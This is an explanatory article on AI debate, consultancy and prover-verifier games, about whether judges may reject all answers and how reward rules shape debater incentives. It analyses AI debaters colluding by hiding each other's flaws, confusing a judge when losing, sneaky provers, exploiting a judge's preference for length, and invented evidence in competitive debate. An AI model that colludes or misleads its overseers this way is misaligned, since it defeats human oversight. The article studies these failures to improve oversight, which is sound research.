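# Letting the judge reject every side in AI debate, consultancy and prover-verifier games

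## The protocols and the verdicts a judge can give

Developers train language models partly on ratings. A person, or a second model standing in for a person, scores answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works only as far as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. Where raters cannot, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, training produces models that merely sound truthful. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more knowledgeable system.

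Several of these methods have AIs argue before the overseer, who acts as judge. In *debate*, two AIs argue against each other. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a solution is correct. Each method ends in a verdict, and the simplest rule for verdicts makes the judge pick one of the answers offered. A looser rule also lets the judge say that it cannot tell, that every answer offered is wrong, or that the right answer is one nobody proposed. The rule affects both what the overseer comes to believe and what the arguing AIs learn to do.

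### Why have AIs argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its proposal on the idea that following a criticism is often easier than finding it. A person can demonstrate some tasks to a machine. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to spot, though the judge might well understand it once a second AI has pointed it out.

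A scaled-down version of one of their examples shows the mechanism. A judge who can add, and can test one number for primality, wants to know how many primes lie below 100. (The judge could count these unaided, but the same method works with a limit hundreds of digits long, when nobody could.) Alice answers 26. The rules require her to split the count, so she gives 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. Bob replies that the second figure is false. Alice must then split that range, Bob again picks the false half, and after at most seven halvings they reach a single number, say 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and Alice loses. The judge now knows that 26 is wrong, but not that the right count is 25, because nobody had to give the correct count.

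Irving and colleagues show that when both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single AI's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, which most theorists believe is a smaller class. They offer this as an analogy. Whether debate works for human judges and real questions depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter.

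### How the protocols run

In the original debate game, two AIs see a question and each states an answer, which can be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, for instance whichever AI said "the most useful true thing", and each AI trains to win as often as it can. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. After training, developers can drop the debate and use the model's opening answer, in which case the judge's verdict serves only as a training reward.

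Most experiments use a simpler game. Michael and colleagues took reading-comprehension questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and assigned each debater one of the two answers. The judge starts by reporting its *credences*, the probabilities it gives to the two answers, which must add up to 100%. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then take turns speaking, and at each of its turns the judge either asks for another round or stops and submits its current credences as its decision. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before these penalties, a judge scores −1 for giving the correct answer 50%, about −0.15 for giving it 90%, and about −3.3 for giving it 10%. Under this rule, a judge does best on average by reporting what it believes.

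Consultancy keeps the two answers but removes one of the debaters. The judge questions a single expert, whom the researchers tell to defend the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one the other half. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls this the assigned form and compares it with open consultancy, in which the expert argues for whichever answer it believes. In the paper's open debate, one debater picks an answer and the other must defend the remaining one.

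More recent work often pairs a single answer with a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice answers a mathematics problem, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is right. The researchers sample the judge eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game. In one of its tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover, which is trained to get a "yes" whether or not there is a plus, sends the coordinates of a patch, and the verifier looks there and accepts or rejects. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to grade-school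 mathematics. Its prover writes a full solution in one of two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that do. The verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. Training alternates between teaching the verifier to separate correct from incorrect solutions and teaching the prover to convince the updated verifier.

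### Some vocabulary from game theory

A game is *zero-sum* when whatever one side gains the other loses. A constant total has the same effect. Alice's 0.75 and Bob's 0.25 fit this description because their rewards add up to 1 whatever the judge decides, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment played a slightly different game, in which each scored the logarithm of the judge's credence in their own answer. Their combined score is −2 when the judge is at 50/50 (−1 each) and about −3.5 at 90/10, so as a pair they do better when the judge is undecided.

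A *Nash equilibrium* is a state of play in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the judge in the holiday debate can rank any two destinations, and each AI names just one. If Alice opens with anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins. So Alice names the best, Bob cannot beat it, and neither has a reason to switch. An equilibrium is *honest* when the players argue honestly and none could raise its expected reward by switching to dishonest argument. In the holiday game, Alice does best by giving the true answer. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both AIs try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. But an equilibrium can also be useless, as when the verifier ignores the prover. Anil and colleagues note that this can be an equilibrium because the prover has no reason to send helpful messages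 that will be ignored, and the verifier has no reason to use unhelpful ones.

*Completeness* and *soundness* describe how far a verifier can be trusted. In the blue-plus task, completeness means that when the plus is present, some message gets the verifier to accept. Soundness means that when the plus is absent, no message does. A verifier needs both properties to be useful, since it could be complete just by always accepting, or sound just by always rejecting.

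Improving one of the two properties tends to weaken the other. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) imagine an organiser who checks an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by testing randomly chosen requirements. For example, if a bad schedule breaks one requirement in ten, the organiser needs 29 random checks to push the chance of accepting it below 5%. But if the organiser also misreads one good entry in a hundred as a conflict, a faultless schedule passes all 29 checks only about 75% of the time. In their protocol, the organiser rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and also rejects it by default when the permitted number of rounds runs out. A failed check is apparent evidence that the claim is false, whereas running out of rounds means only that nobody has shown it to be true. An overseer who records both simply as "rejected"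 can't later tell which one happened.

### Telling the verdicts apart

A *forced choice* requires the judge to name one of the offered answers. A judge may instead report only its credences. A *rejection* is any verdict that adopts none of the offered answers. It can be an *abstention*, where the judge declares that it cannot tell which answer is right; a *both-wrong verdict*, where the judge finds that every offered answer is incorrect; or an *own answer*, where the judge gives an answer that no side proposed.

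An invented example shows how these differ. Two AIs are asked what year the town library moved into its present building. One answers 1962 and the other 1971. Both have read the town archive, but the judge has not.

| What the archive shows | Verdict that fits | Result of a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| The library moved in 1962. | 1962 | The judge can still be right; nothing is lost. |
| It moved in 1967. | Both wrong, or 1967 as an own answer if the argument brought the date out | The overseer ends up with a wrong date whichever side wins. |
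| It never moved; this is its first building. | Both wrong, with "it never moved" as an own answer | The overseer ends up with a wrong date and a move that never happened. |
| A fire destroyed the relevant records, and the surviving papers favour neither date. | Abstention | The overseer ends up with a guess that looks like a finding. |

The library that never moved is a case of *false presupposition*, where the question assumes something untrue. A bare both-wrong verdict is accurate here but doesn't correct the assumption, so a judge who rejects both dates may go on looking for a third. The grading instructions reproduced in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) set a higher standard, under which a response passes if it challenges the presupposition, for instance by correcting it, rejecting the premise or reframing the question. A judge who can give its own answer can do this.

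A judge can easily confuse the library that never moved with the one whose records burned, because in both cases it looks for proof of a move and finds none. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that language models make this mistake. Methods that made models better at rejecting questions with false presuppositions consistently made them worse at questions whose presuppositions were true. This happened because the fact-checking step often rejected presuppositions it merely could not verify. If a protocol offers the judge both an abstention and a both-wrong verdict, its instructions therefore have to explain the difference.

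In *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of fact-checking models, Xu (2026) divides abstention into cases of insufficient evidence and cases of conflicting evidence. The library's evidence is insufficient after the fire, and finding a lost file could fix that. If the council minutes had given 1962 and the plaque on the building 1971, the evidence would conflict. Xu's point is that the judge would then have no missing evidence to look for, although a third document might still break the tie in a case this simple. Xu uses the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The best verdict here is an own answer that explains for whom the claim fails and for whom it might hold, and "I cannot tell" would be a poor substitute.

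The harm from an abstention depends on what happens to the question afterwards. Statisticians use two measures to describe a system that can abstain: its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) adds that when declined cases go to another decision maker, evaluation should cover the output of the whole system. If the library question goes to a historian, abstaining may do little harm.

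Credences cannot replace all these verdicts. If the probabilities for two answers must total 100%, a doubtful judge can report 50/50, but that is also the natural report from a judge who is certain that the library moved in 1967, or from one who knows that it never moved. The overseer therefore cannot tell whether the judge knows the truth or is unsure. The logarithmic score also cannot be calculated when neither answer is correct, because it depends on the probability given to the correct answer. In a comment on Abram Demski's 2020 post *How should AI debate be judged?*, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the judge give each answer a separate probability of being correct, and these need not total 100%. Low probabilities for both would then amount to a both-wrong verdict, and middling ones for both to an abstention, but the judge would still have no way to name 1967.

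Some games let the judge give its own answer from the start. In an early experiment that OpenAI describes, debaters reveal six pixels of a handwritten digit and the judge guesses the digit. One debater tries to get a correct guess and the other tries to get any incorrect one. The judge can guess any digit unless the rules make the debaters declare theirs in advance, in which case it chooses between those two.

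### Are binary questions really binary?

Demski's post and the discussion under it contain the clearest objection to forced choice. The discussion began with a practical problem that arises when debaters choose their own answers. If both debaters are copies of one network, they will often give the same answer, and then there is no contest to learn from. If the rules require the second debater to give a different answer from the first, a judge who knows this will suspect that the second is usually wrong. Kosoy recommended avoiding both problems by using questions with two possible answers and assigning one to each debater.

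Demski reports that Misha Yagudin criticized debates with two fixed options because questions that look binary rarely are. Too many of them have answers like "it depends" or "both are wrong". The most useful answer often exposes a false or fuzzy assumption in the question, and two fixed options don't allow for it. Debaters held to those options will also tend to end up arguing about interpretation.

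Nobody in the discussion counted how many questions behave this way, so "too many" is an impression. Later researchers have had to work around the problem. Xu's study uses a fact-checking benchmark with labels for conflicting and for insufficient evidence, as well as "supported" and "refuted". Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required each debater to reason consistently with its general stance on the topic. The researchers feared that models fine-tuned to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up defending the same content in different words.

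The objection is weaker against the original game than against its successors. When debaters choose their own answers, one of them can answer "it never moved", and a judge choosing between that and "1971" doesn't need an option to reject both. The original verdict also only compares the two answers. If the truth is 1967 and the AIs offer 1966 and 1990, preferring 1966 may be a good training signal even though both are wrong. Forced choice causes problems when somebody else has fixed the answers, when both debaters miss the right one, or when the overseer means to act on the verdict.

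Most experiments cannot show this damage because their questions always give the judge one correct answer and one wrong one. Michael and colleagues started from four-option questions and kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) kept the correct answer and a random wrong one. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of one true and one false statement. Even in the open debate of 2024, the second debater gets the remaining answer, so one of the two is always right. This design is useful because it gives a clear standard of correctness and a 50% baseline, but it excludes the cases in the second and third rows of the table. A both-wrong verdict is therefore always an error in these experiments, so offering the judge that option could not raise measured accuracy by allowing a correct verdict.

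The design also makes refutation more powerful. A judge who knows that exactly one answer is right can treat a disproof of one as proof of the other. Suppose instead that each answer has a 40% chance of being right, with a 20% chance that both are wrong. If a debater then disproves 1971, the probability of 1962 rises to 40 out of 60, or 67%, rather than the 100% it would reach under the experimenters' guarantee.

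*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops the guarantee that one side is right. A proposer writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules the solution correct or incorrect, so a proposer and a critic who agree on a bad solution can both lose. Working alone, the models used as debaters solved between 60.5% and 73.7% of the problems. The lowest figure is for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of abstract visual puzzles, where it failed on 39.5%. Two answers written separately by this model would both be wrong on about 16% of the puzzles if its errors were independent, and on 39.5% if it always failed on the same ones. The real figure is probably somewhere between, because hard puzzles tend to be hard on every attempt.

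## What each side earns when the judge rejects both

If two AIs can both be wrong on a sixth or more of a set of hard puzzles, a judge who is free to reject both answers will do so fairly often, and training needs a reward for those cases. The winner of an ordinary debate earns 1 and the loser earns 0. Suppose for now that when the judge rejects both answers, the debaters, Alice and Bob, each earn r. Some values of r give them a common interest in what the judge concludes. That is a problem because Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by self-play on a zero-sum game, in which they have no such interest.

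### When the total stays constant

The two rewards add up to 1 when the judge picks a winner and to 2r when the judge rejects both answers, so the total is constant only if r is one half.

To see what follows from other values, let d be the probability that the judge picks a winner at all, and let p be Alice's chance of winning if it does. The expected rewards are then:

- Alice: dp + (1 − d)r
- Bob: d(1 − p) + (1 − d)r
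- Both together: 2r + (1 − 2r)d

If r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so the pair earns more when the judge decides more often. If r is above one half, the pair earns more when the judge rejects more often. If r is one half, the pair's total is 1 whether the judge decides or rejects.

An outcome that benefits the two debaters as a pair may not benefit each of them. Suppose Alice has a 60% chance of winning if the judge picks a winner. The table shows how each debater's expected reward changes if the judge rejects both instead.

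| r | Alice | Bob | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

At r = 0.3, both debaters want to avoid a rejection as long as each has more than a 30% chance of winning. If Alice's chance rose to 80%, Bob would have only a 20% chance and would prefer a rejection. At r = 0, even a debater with almost no chance of winning prefers a decision. At r = 0.7, both prefer a rejection unless one of them has more than a 70% chance of winning. Few designers would choose a value that high on purpose, but a scoring rule can have the same effect by accident. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the logarithmic scores gave the debaters a higher combined score when the judge was undecided.

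One half matters only because it is midway between a win and a loss, so in a game with rewards of +1 and −1, the matching value is 0. The total also stays constant when a rejection counts as a win for the critic, who receives 1 while the other side receives 0. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, eight votes set the reward, and a four-four split gives each side one half. That judge never formally rejects anything, but a tied vote gives the debaters the same reward as a rejection at r = 0.5.

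### Keeping quiet together

A low r can lead debaters to leave flaws unmentioned. Suppose r is 0.1 in the case of the library that moved in 1967, where Alice argues for 1962 and Bob for 1971. Each has a document that refutes the other's date.

If neither debater produces their document, the judge has no reason to prefer either date, so each debater wins half the time and has an expected reward of 0.5. If only Alice produces hers, the judge rejects 1971 and she earns 1. If both produce their documents, the judge rejects both dates and each debater earns 0.1. The overseer wants this last outcome, but it gives the debaters the lowest combined reward.

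That alone does not make silence stable. If the debaters spoke once and simultaneously, each would do better by producing the document whatever the other did, since 1 is more than 0.5 and 0.1 is more than 0. But debaters usually take turns, so Bob can answer if Alice produces the document. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the debate ends before he answers. Alice then expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 from producing it, and 0.5 from keeping quiet if Bob does too. Bob has the same choice, so neither has a reason to speak first.

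With r at 0.5, attacking would earn Alice 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 on average, so she would attack. In general, attacking is better than staying silent if the chance of escaping a reply is greater than (0.5 − r)/(1 − r). At r = 0.5, any chance above zero is enough. A fixed and known last turn would also end the silence, because the last speaker can attack safely, which gives the speaker before that a strong reason to attack first.

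In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe an incentive for AIs not to expose each other's flaws: "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They expect this incentive if both AIs lose reward when a debate is inconclusive, or if both gain reward when both answers seem good, even though both rules sound sensible.

### Confusing the judge when you expect to lose

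Setting r at one half removes the common interest, but the side that expects to lose still gains from a rejection. Suppose Alice has a 20% chance of winning and can confuse the argument enough that the judge rejects both sides half the time. Her expected reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. Bob's falls by the same amount, from 0.8 to 0.65, so he has an equally strong incentive to clarify the argument.

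Which side succeeds depends on how hard it is to explain things. Kovařík and Carey construct debates in which one side can raise a problem in one round that the other needs several rounds to explain away. The judge may run out of patience first and go with a surface impression, which may be wrong. Kovařík and Carey also expect that a losing debater will sometimes complicate the debate to make the result less predictable, as human players do in Go.

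A completely confused judge who must pick a winner can only guess. If the guess is a fair coin toss, each side expects a reward of one half, the same as after a rejection at r = 0.5. Alice therefore gains the same 0.15 from confusing this judge, so her gain does not come from the option to reject. Compared with a fair guess, allowing rejection at one half changes what the overseer does with the debate but not the debaters' expected rewards. If a confused judge instead leans towards, say, the more fluent speaker, that speaker gains more from the confusion.

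With a lower r, Alice would gain less from confusing the judge, and at r = 0.2 she would gain nothing. But a lower r would also bring back the debaters' shared interest in staying silent whenever the contest is close. No single r removes both problems. Setting r to one half removes the shared interest but leaves every losing debater with a reason to confuse the judge, while setting it to zero removes that reason but brings back the shared interest.

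*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives some mathematical support for allowing a half-half result. It studies whether a judge can ever do better by not naming an outright winner. For every pair of arguments the two sides might make, the judge announces in advance how likely each side is to win. The two probabilities add up to 1, and the truth limits which arguments each side has available.

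In one constructed example, a judge makes fewer mistakes by sometimes splitting the chances of winning evenly than by always naming an outright winner. There are four possible arguments, three of which beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. In 90% of debates each side has just one of these three, and the judge can arrange for the right side to win every time. In 6% of debates only the wrong side can use the fourth argument, and in the remaining 4% it is the only argument the right side has. A rule that splits the chances evenly when the fourth argument meets any of the others picks the wrong side in 5% of all debates. Any rule that always names an outright winner picks the wrong side in at least 5.6%.

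The difference is small, and Heckett and Conitzer built the example to show that such a difference can exist. Their judge also acts on one of the answers after tossing the coin. A judge who could adopt neither answer would give the debaters the same expected rewards and might avoid some of the remaining 5%.

A debater can learn to exploit the judge even when the two sides' rewards add up to a constant. In early runs of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Alice's and Bob's rewards added up to 1. Because the judge favoured long answers, Bob's critiques grew much longer until he won on almost all problems. The researchers had to impose limits of up to 150 words, which also kept Bob from explaining some criticisms clearly. They think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players.

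### Kovařík's case against penalising both sides

Vojtěch Kovařík made the best-known argument for keeping the two sides' total reward constant in 2020, and Abram Demski quotes it in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* before arguing for the opposite. Kovařík says that penalising both AIs when a debate is inconclusive, or rewarding both when both propose good solutions, would probably improve a discussion between people but would very likely break debate as a safety method.

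In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a flaw in the opponent's proposal that is fatal but hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but Kovařík says that doing so becomes counterproductive if both sides lose when the judge is confused.

The example works on one reading, in which the extra 5 percentage points apply when the judge is not confused. Alice, the debater, starts with an even chance of winning. If she speaks, the judge is confused in 10% of debates, and she wins 55% of the other 90%. If she scores 0 when the judge is confused, her expected score is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so she does slightly better by keeping quiet and taking 0.5. If confusion counts as a draw, she also gets 0.1 × 0.5, for a total of 0.545, so she speaks.

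Kovařík's wording also fits the other reading, in which the 5 points are unconditional. Alice's overall chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%, the judge ends up confused 10% of the time, and Bob wins the remaining 35%. Alice then does better by pointing out the flaw even if she scores 0 when the judge is confused, since 0.55 is more than 0.5. She would do better to stay quiet only if confusion were penalized more harshly than an ordinary loss, with r below −0.5.

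Even on the favourable reading, Alice expects 0.495 + 0.1r from speaking, so she speaks whenever r, the reward for a rejection, is above 0.05. The example is therefore evidence against a reward of 0, but not against a reward of 0.3.

A debater who is already ahead has less reason to point out a flaw. Suppose Alice has an 80% chance of winning, and pointing out a flaw in Bob's answer would raise it to 85% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Her expected reward for speaking is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1r, which exceeds 0.8 only if r is above 0.35. If the risk of confusion were 20%, even a draw (r = 0.5) would not be enough, because her expected reward would be 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78. Keeping the debaters' total reward constant therefore does not guarantee that they report every flaw they see. Alice's silence may do little harm when her own answer is right, but when both answers are wrong,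 the judge adopts hers without hearing every flaw in Bob's.

Kovařík's more general point still holds despite the arithmetic. He says any departure from fully opposed rewards will likely make debaters weigh each flaw they could point out against the total reward they share. The library debaters with r = 0.1 faced this choice, and the effect on them was large.

Later designs have mostly kept opposed rewards. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines debate as a game in which one side receives a payoff V and the other −V. For the game to succeed, every equilibrium must lead the answering AI to correct answers on almost all questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires that no dishonest answer earn a debater more than an honest one at equilibrium, and that debaters with realistic computing power be able to reach that equilibrium in training.

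Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame competition between debaters for debate's failures. They had pairs of language models look for errors in another model's responses, and scored the results with a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors. In the competitive version, each debater tried to win over the judge. In a collaborative version, debaters had instructions to supply missing evidence and accept correct points from the other side. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone. Collaborative debate was the only version that beat the better model on average. The competitive transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims.

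This is evidence that telling current models to win can make them mislead a judge. It is weaker evidence about r, because Chen and colleagues set the incentives through prompts and did not train the debaters on rewards. In their theory, the reward is the amount of information a message carries about the correct answer, which an overseer who doesn't know that answer cannot calculate. Their proof that collaboration is at least as good also assumes the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for collaborative debate, which largely settles the comparison in advance.

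### Demski's alternative

Demski wanted a rule under which a beaten debater stops arguing. In the usual game, a losing debater gains nothing by conceding, and some researchers forbid it. Carro and colleagues, for example, instructed their AI debaters not to concede.

In Demski's scheme, two AIs take turns, and the first opens with a proposal. The human judges each contribution as it is made, assuming that nobody will refute it later. A debater earns +1 for an apparently decisive refutation of the previous argument, and the debater who made that argument loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0. Scores accumulate, and the debate may end at random after each turn.

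Demski illustrates this with someone who has found a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so the second AI gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second AI concedes, so each ends on −1. Each successful refutation lowers the pair's combined score by one point, so two debaters who refute each other's proposals both finish below zero, much as they would under a low r.

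The penalty is 2, rather than the 1 that would have kept the total constant, to discourage debaters from lying in the hope of having the last word. Suppose a debater has just lost an argument and has only a dishonest reply left. The reply earns 1 by convincing the judge for the moment, but the opponent will refute it unless the debate ends first, which happens with probability q. Conceding earns 0. With a penalty of 1, the lie earns 1 − (1 − q) = q on average, so the debater always tries it. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 1, so conceding is better whenever q is below one half. If q is 10%, the lie earns an average of 0.1 under the first rule and −0.8 under the second.

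Because the scores accumulate, a debater who has lied once faces the same choice at the next turn and has no special reason to keep lying. Demski's argument also assumes that for every bad argument, some explanation would show a human judge what is wrong with it. If both debaters are honest and can find these explanations, and the debate is likely enough to continue, then each would immediately refute a lie by the other, so honesty is an equilibrium.

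The honest equilibrium may be one of several. Good arguments may also have replies that would fool the judge. A debater then risks losing 2 points after any statement, true or false, so conceding at the first opportunity becomes reasonable. Demski compares this case to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better individually by harming the other and both end up worse off. An honest pair also concedes early, because neither has anything to object to. An overseer who sees a short debate therefore can't tell whether the opening answer was good or the second AI was afraid to attack it. Short debates also give the AIs little practice at refuting lies. The scheme would fail the test in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which requires correct answers in every equilibrium.

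The penalty that deters lies also deters some honest objections. Suppose Bob hears a lie and has an honest refutation that will convince the judge 60% of the time, while Alice will defeat it with another lie the other 40%. With a penalty of 2, he expects 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 from speaking, so he concedes. With a penalty of 1, he would expect +0.2 and speak. Demski shows that, with the penalty of 2, a refutation has to be more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted in turn.

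Demski also noted that if the second AI can concede without losing any reward, both AIs can be honest throughout. If developers had a tool that could detect lying inside a neural network, they could then penalise the lies it found without doing damage. They could not simply do this in a zero-sum debate that requires two different answers, because one debater always has to defend the worse answer and is therefore supposed to argue for a falsehood.

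A commenter raised the common worry that debaters might collude if their rewards aren't fully opposed. Demski thought this assumes too much foresight in the training process. If training rewards each statement only for its immediate effect, players in a prisoner's dilemma learn to betray each other, and debaters would learn to attack. The library example partly supports this, since silence there was stable only because Alice took Bob's reply into account. But Demski's rule also counts the next statement, which is enough for a debater to learn that attacks provoke replies that reduce its reward. Demski accepted that some training methods would have to be avoided, and that a model might develop goals of its own that include colluding.

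### Shah's objections and what Demski conceded

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the unusual scoring solved anything. In a long exchange under the post, Shah pointed out that an equilibrium depends on which arguments win, so a dishonest debater may keep arguing to the end without it mattering if those arguments fail. Under Demski's own assumption, an honest debater can always refute a dishonest argument. If some honest arguments have no convincing dishonest reply, and the debate is long enough to reach them, the honest side makes the last convincing argument, so ordinary zero-sum scoring already rewards honesty.

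Demski replied that such an equilibrium can be weak. In a debate with turns, if the first AI tells the truth, the second may be no worse off lying than conceding. Any imperfection in the first AI's play then makes lying the better option. Shah agreed that weaker debaters might behave this way in practice, but didn't accept it as a claim about equilibrium.

Shah's other objection was more damaging. If every argument, honest ones included, has a reply that convinces the judge, then nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. Under +1 and −2, the first AI can open with a lie, and the second will concede because it expects any honest refutation to be beaten by another lie. That is worse than the zero-sum game, where the second AI would have objected. Demski answered, "You're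 right, that's really bad", and accepted that the chance of a successful dishonest reply would have to stay below 50% in all cases.

Demski eventually conceded the main point and added a note saying the post doesn't provide much of an argument for scoring without a constant total. If a liar can keep producing convincing replies forever, the judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, which is a bigger problem than the scoring. If liars run out of replies, the larger penalty is hardly needed. Demski still thought lies might be harder to find than honest refutations during training, even if a perfect debater could find both. But that would also be a reason to trust debate under ordinary scoring, and Demski wrote that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for the new scheme to help. The exchange also left Demski less confident in debate generally, because the usual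 argument for an honest equilibrium requires that misleading replies not exist, a much stronger condition than their being hard to find.

Demski had argued that a single round of debate is of little use because a dishonest opening can fool the judge. Shah thought this followed only if the judge was forced to decide. Shah would let the judge admit to not knowing, and then either pay neither debater or divide the reward between them. Paying neither sets r at 0, which gives the debaters a common interest in avoiding rejection, while dividing the reward sets r at one half, which doesn't.

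Demski answered that a badly misled judge would not abstain anyway. For example, a person checking an AI's proposed route for a travelling salesman might approve it without checking the distances whenever the AI uses words like "democratic" or "peaceful", and feel no doubt. The option to abstain helps only when the judge notices that something is wrong, and no choice of r can make the judge notice.

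### Paying one side while adopting neither answer

So far the verdict has fixed the reward, but Kovařík and Carey's framework makes them separate steps. The debaters first receive their utilities, and then an answer becomes the outcome. By default, this is the answer of the debater with the higher utility. As an extension, Kovařík and Carey suggest that the judge could select the outcome by another rule or have the option of ignoring "suspicious or uninformative debates".

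A judge could therefore reject both dates for the library and still award 1 to the side that argued better and 0 to the other, so the total is 1 after every debate. Neither side gains or loses from a rejection itself, so Alice and Bob have no reason to protect each other's answers. A losing debater can still gain by confusing the judge, but only if the judge loses track of who argued better.

The separation also lets the overseer reject debates for reasons that have little to do with either side's conduct. Kovařík and Carey recommend checking how much the rewards change when the debaters speak in the opposite order. If the change is large, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. An overseer could run each debate in both orders, reward the winner each time, and adopt an answer only if it wins both times.

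If developers drop the debate after training, the verdict matters only through its effect on the reward, so a rejection that leaves the reward unchanged teaches the model exactly what forced choice would have taught it. The rejection does help an overseer who wants to use the result of this particular debate, because they don't end up with a wrong date.

The training could even be harmful. Say the rules assign 1962 to Alice, the judge establishes that both dates are wrong, and Alice gets the reward of 1 for having made the better case. Training then makes arguments like hers more likely, although the judge knows that her conclusion is false. Over many such debates the AIs would get better at defending wrong answers. The danger is smaller when debaters choose their own answers, because rewarding the less mistaken side still trains both to be more accurate. But to reward accuracy, the judge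 has to know roughly what the right answer is, and a judge who has abstained doesn't know that.

The judge could also reward criticism alone. In the library debate, Alice has refuted 1971 and Bob has refuted 1962. If they did so equally well, each gets one half, which is the same as setting r = 0.5. The losing side then again has an incentive to cause confusion.

When a rejection gives each debater one half, a losing debater gains by confusing the judge, because one half is more than it could expect from a decision. In theory, the judge could remove this incentive by splitting the reward according to each debater's chance of winning before the confusion began. If Alice's chance was 20%, she would get 0.2 and Bob 0.8. The total is still 1, and each gets what they could already expect. But the judge would need a reliable record of each debater's chances throughout the debate, and the debaters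 could manipulate that record too. Alice could make a striking false claim, wait for her estimated chance of winning to rise to 70%, and then confuse the judge before Bob has explained what was wrong with the claim.

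## Must the winner prove its case, or only survive attack?

The judge needs a rule for when to reject every side. Suppose Alice says the library moved in 1962, because the council voted for the move in 1961 and such moves usually take a year. Bob disputes neither statement but answers 1971, without support. Under a *comparative standard*, the judge treats a claim as true if the other side had the chance to refute it and didn't, so Alice wins. Under a *proof standard*, a side wins only if its case would convince the judge on its own. A vote and a usual delay don't show when the library moved, so this judge rejects both dates.

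The main theoretical result about debate, that it can settle any problem in PSPACE, depends on the comparative standard, even though the proof standard sounds safer.

### What unrefuted claims make possible

Irving and colleagues' result concerns a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is 3, doubling the question's length multiplies the work by at most about eight. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but doesn't limit time. For example, a program can count the primes below a 300-digit number by testing each number in turn and keeping a running total, which needs very little memory but takes about 10^300 steps.

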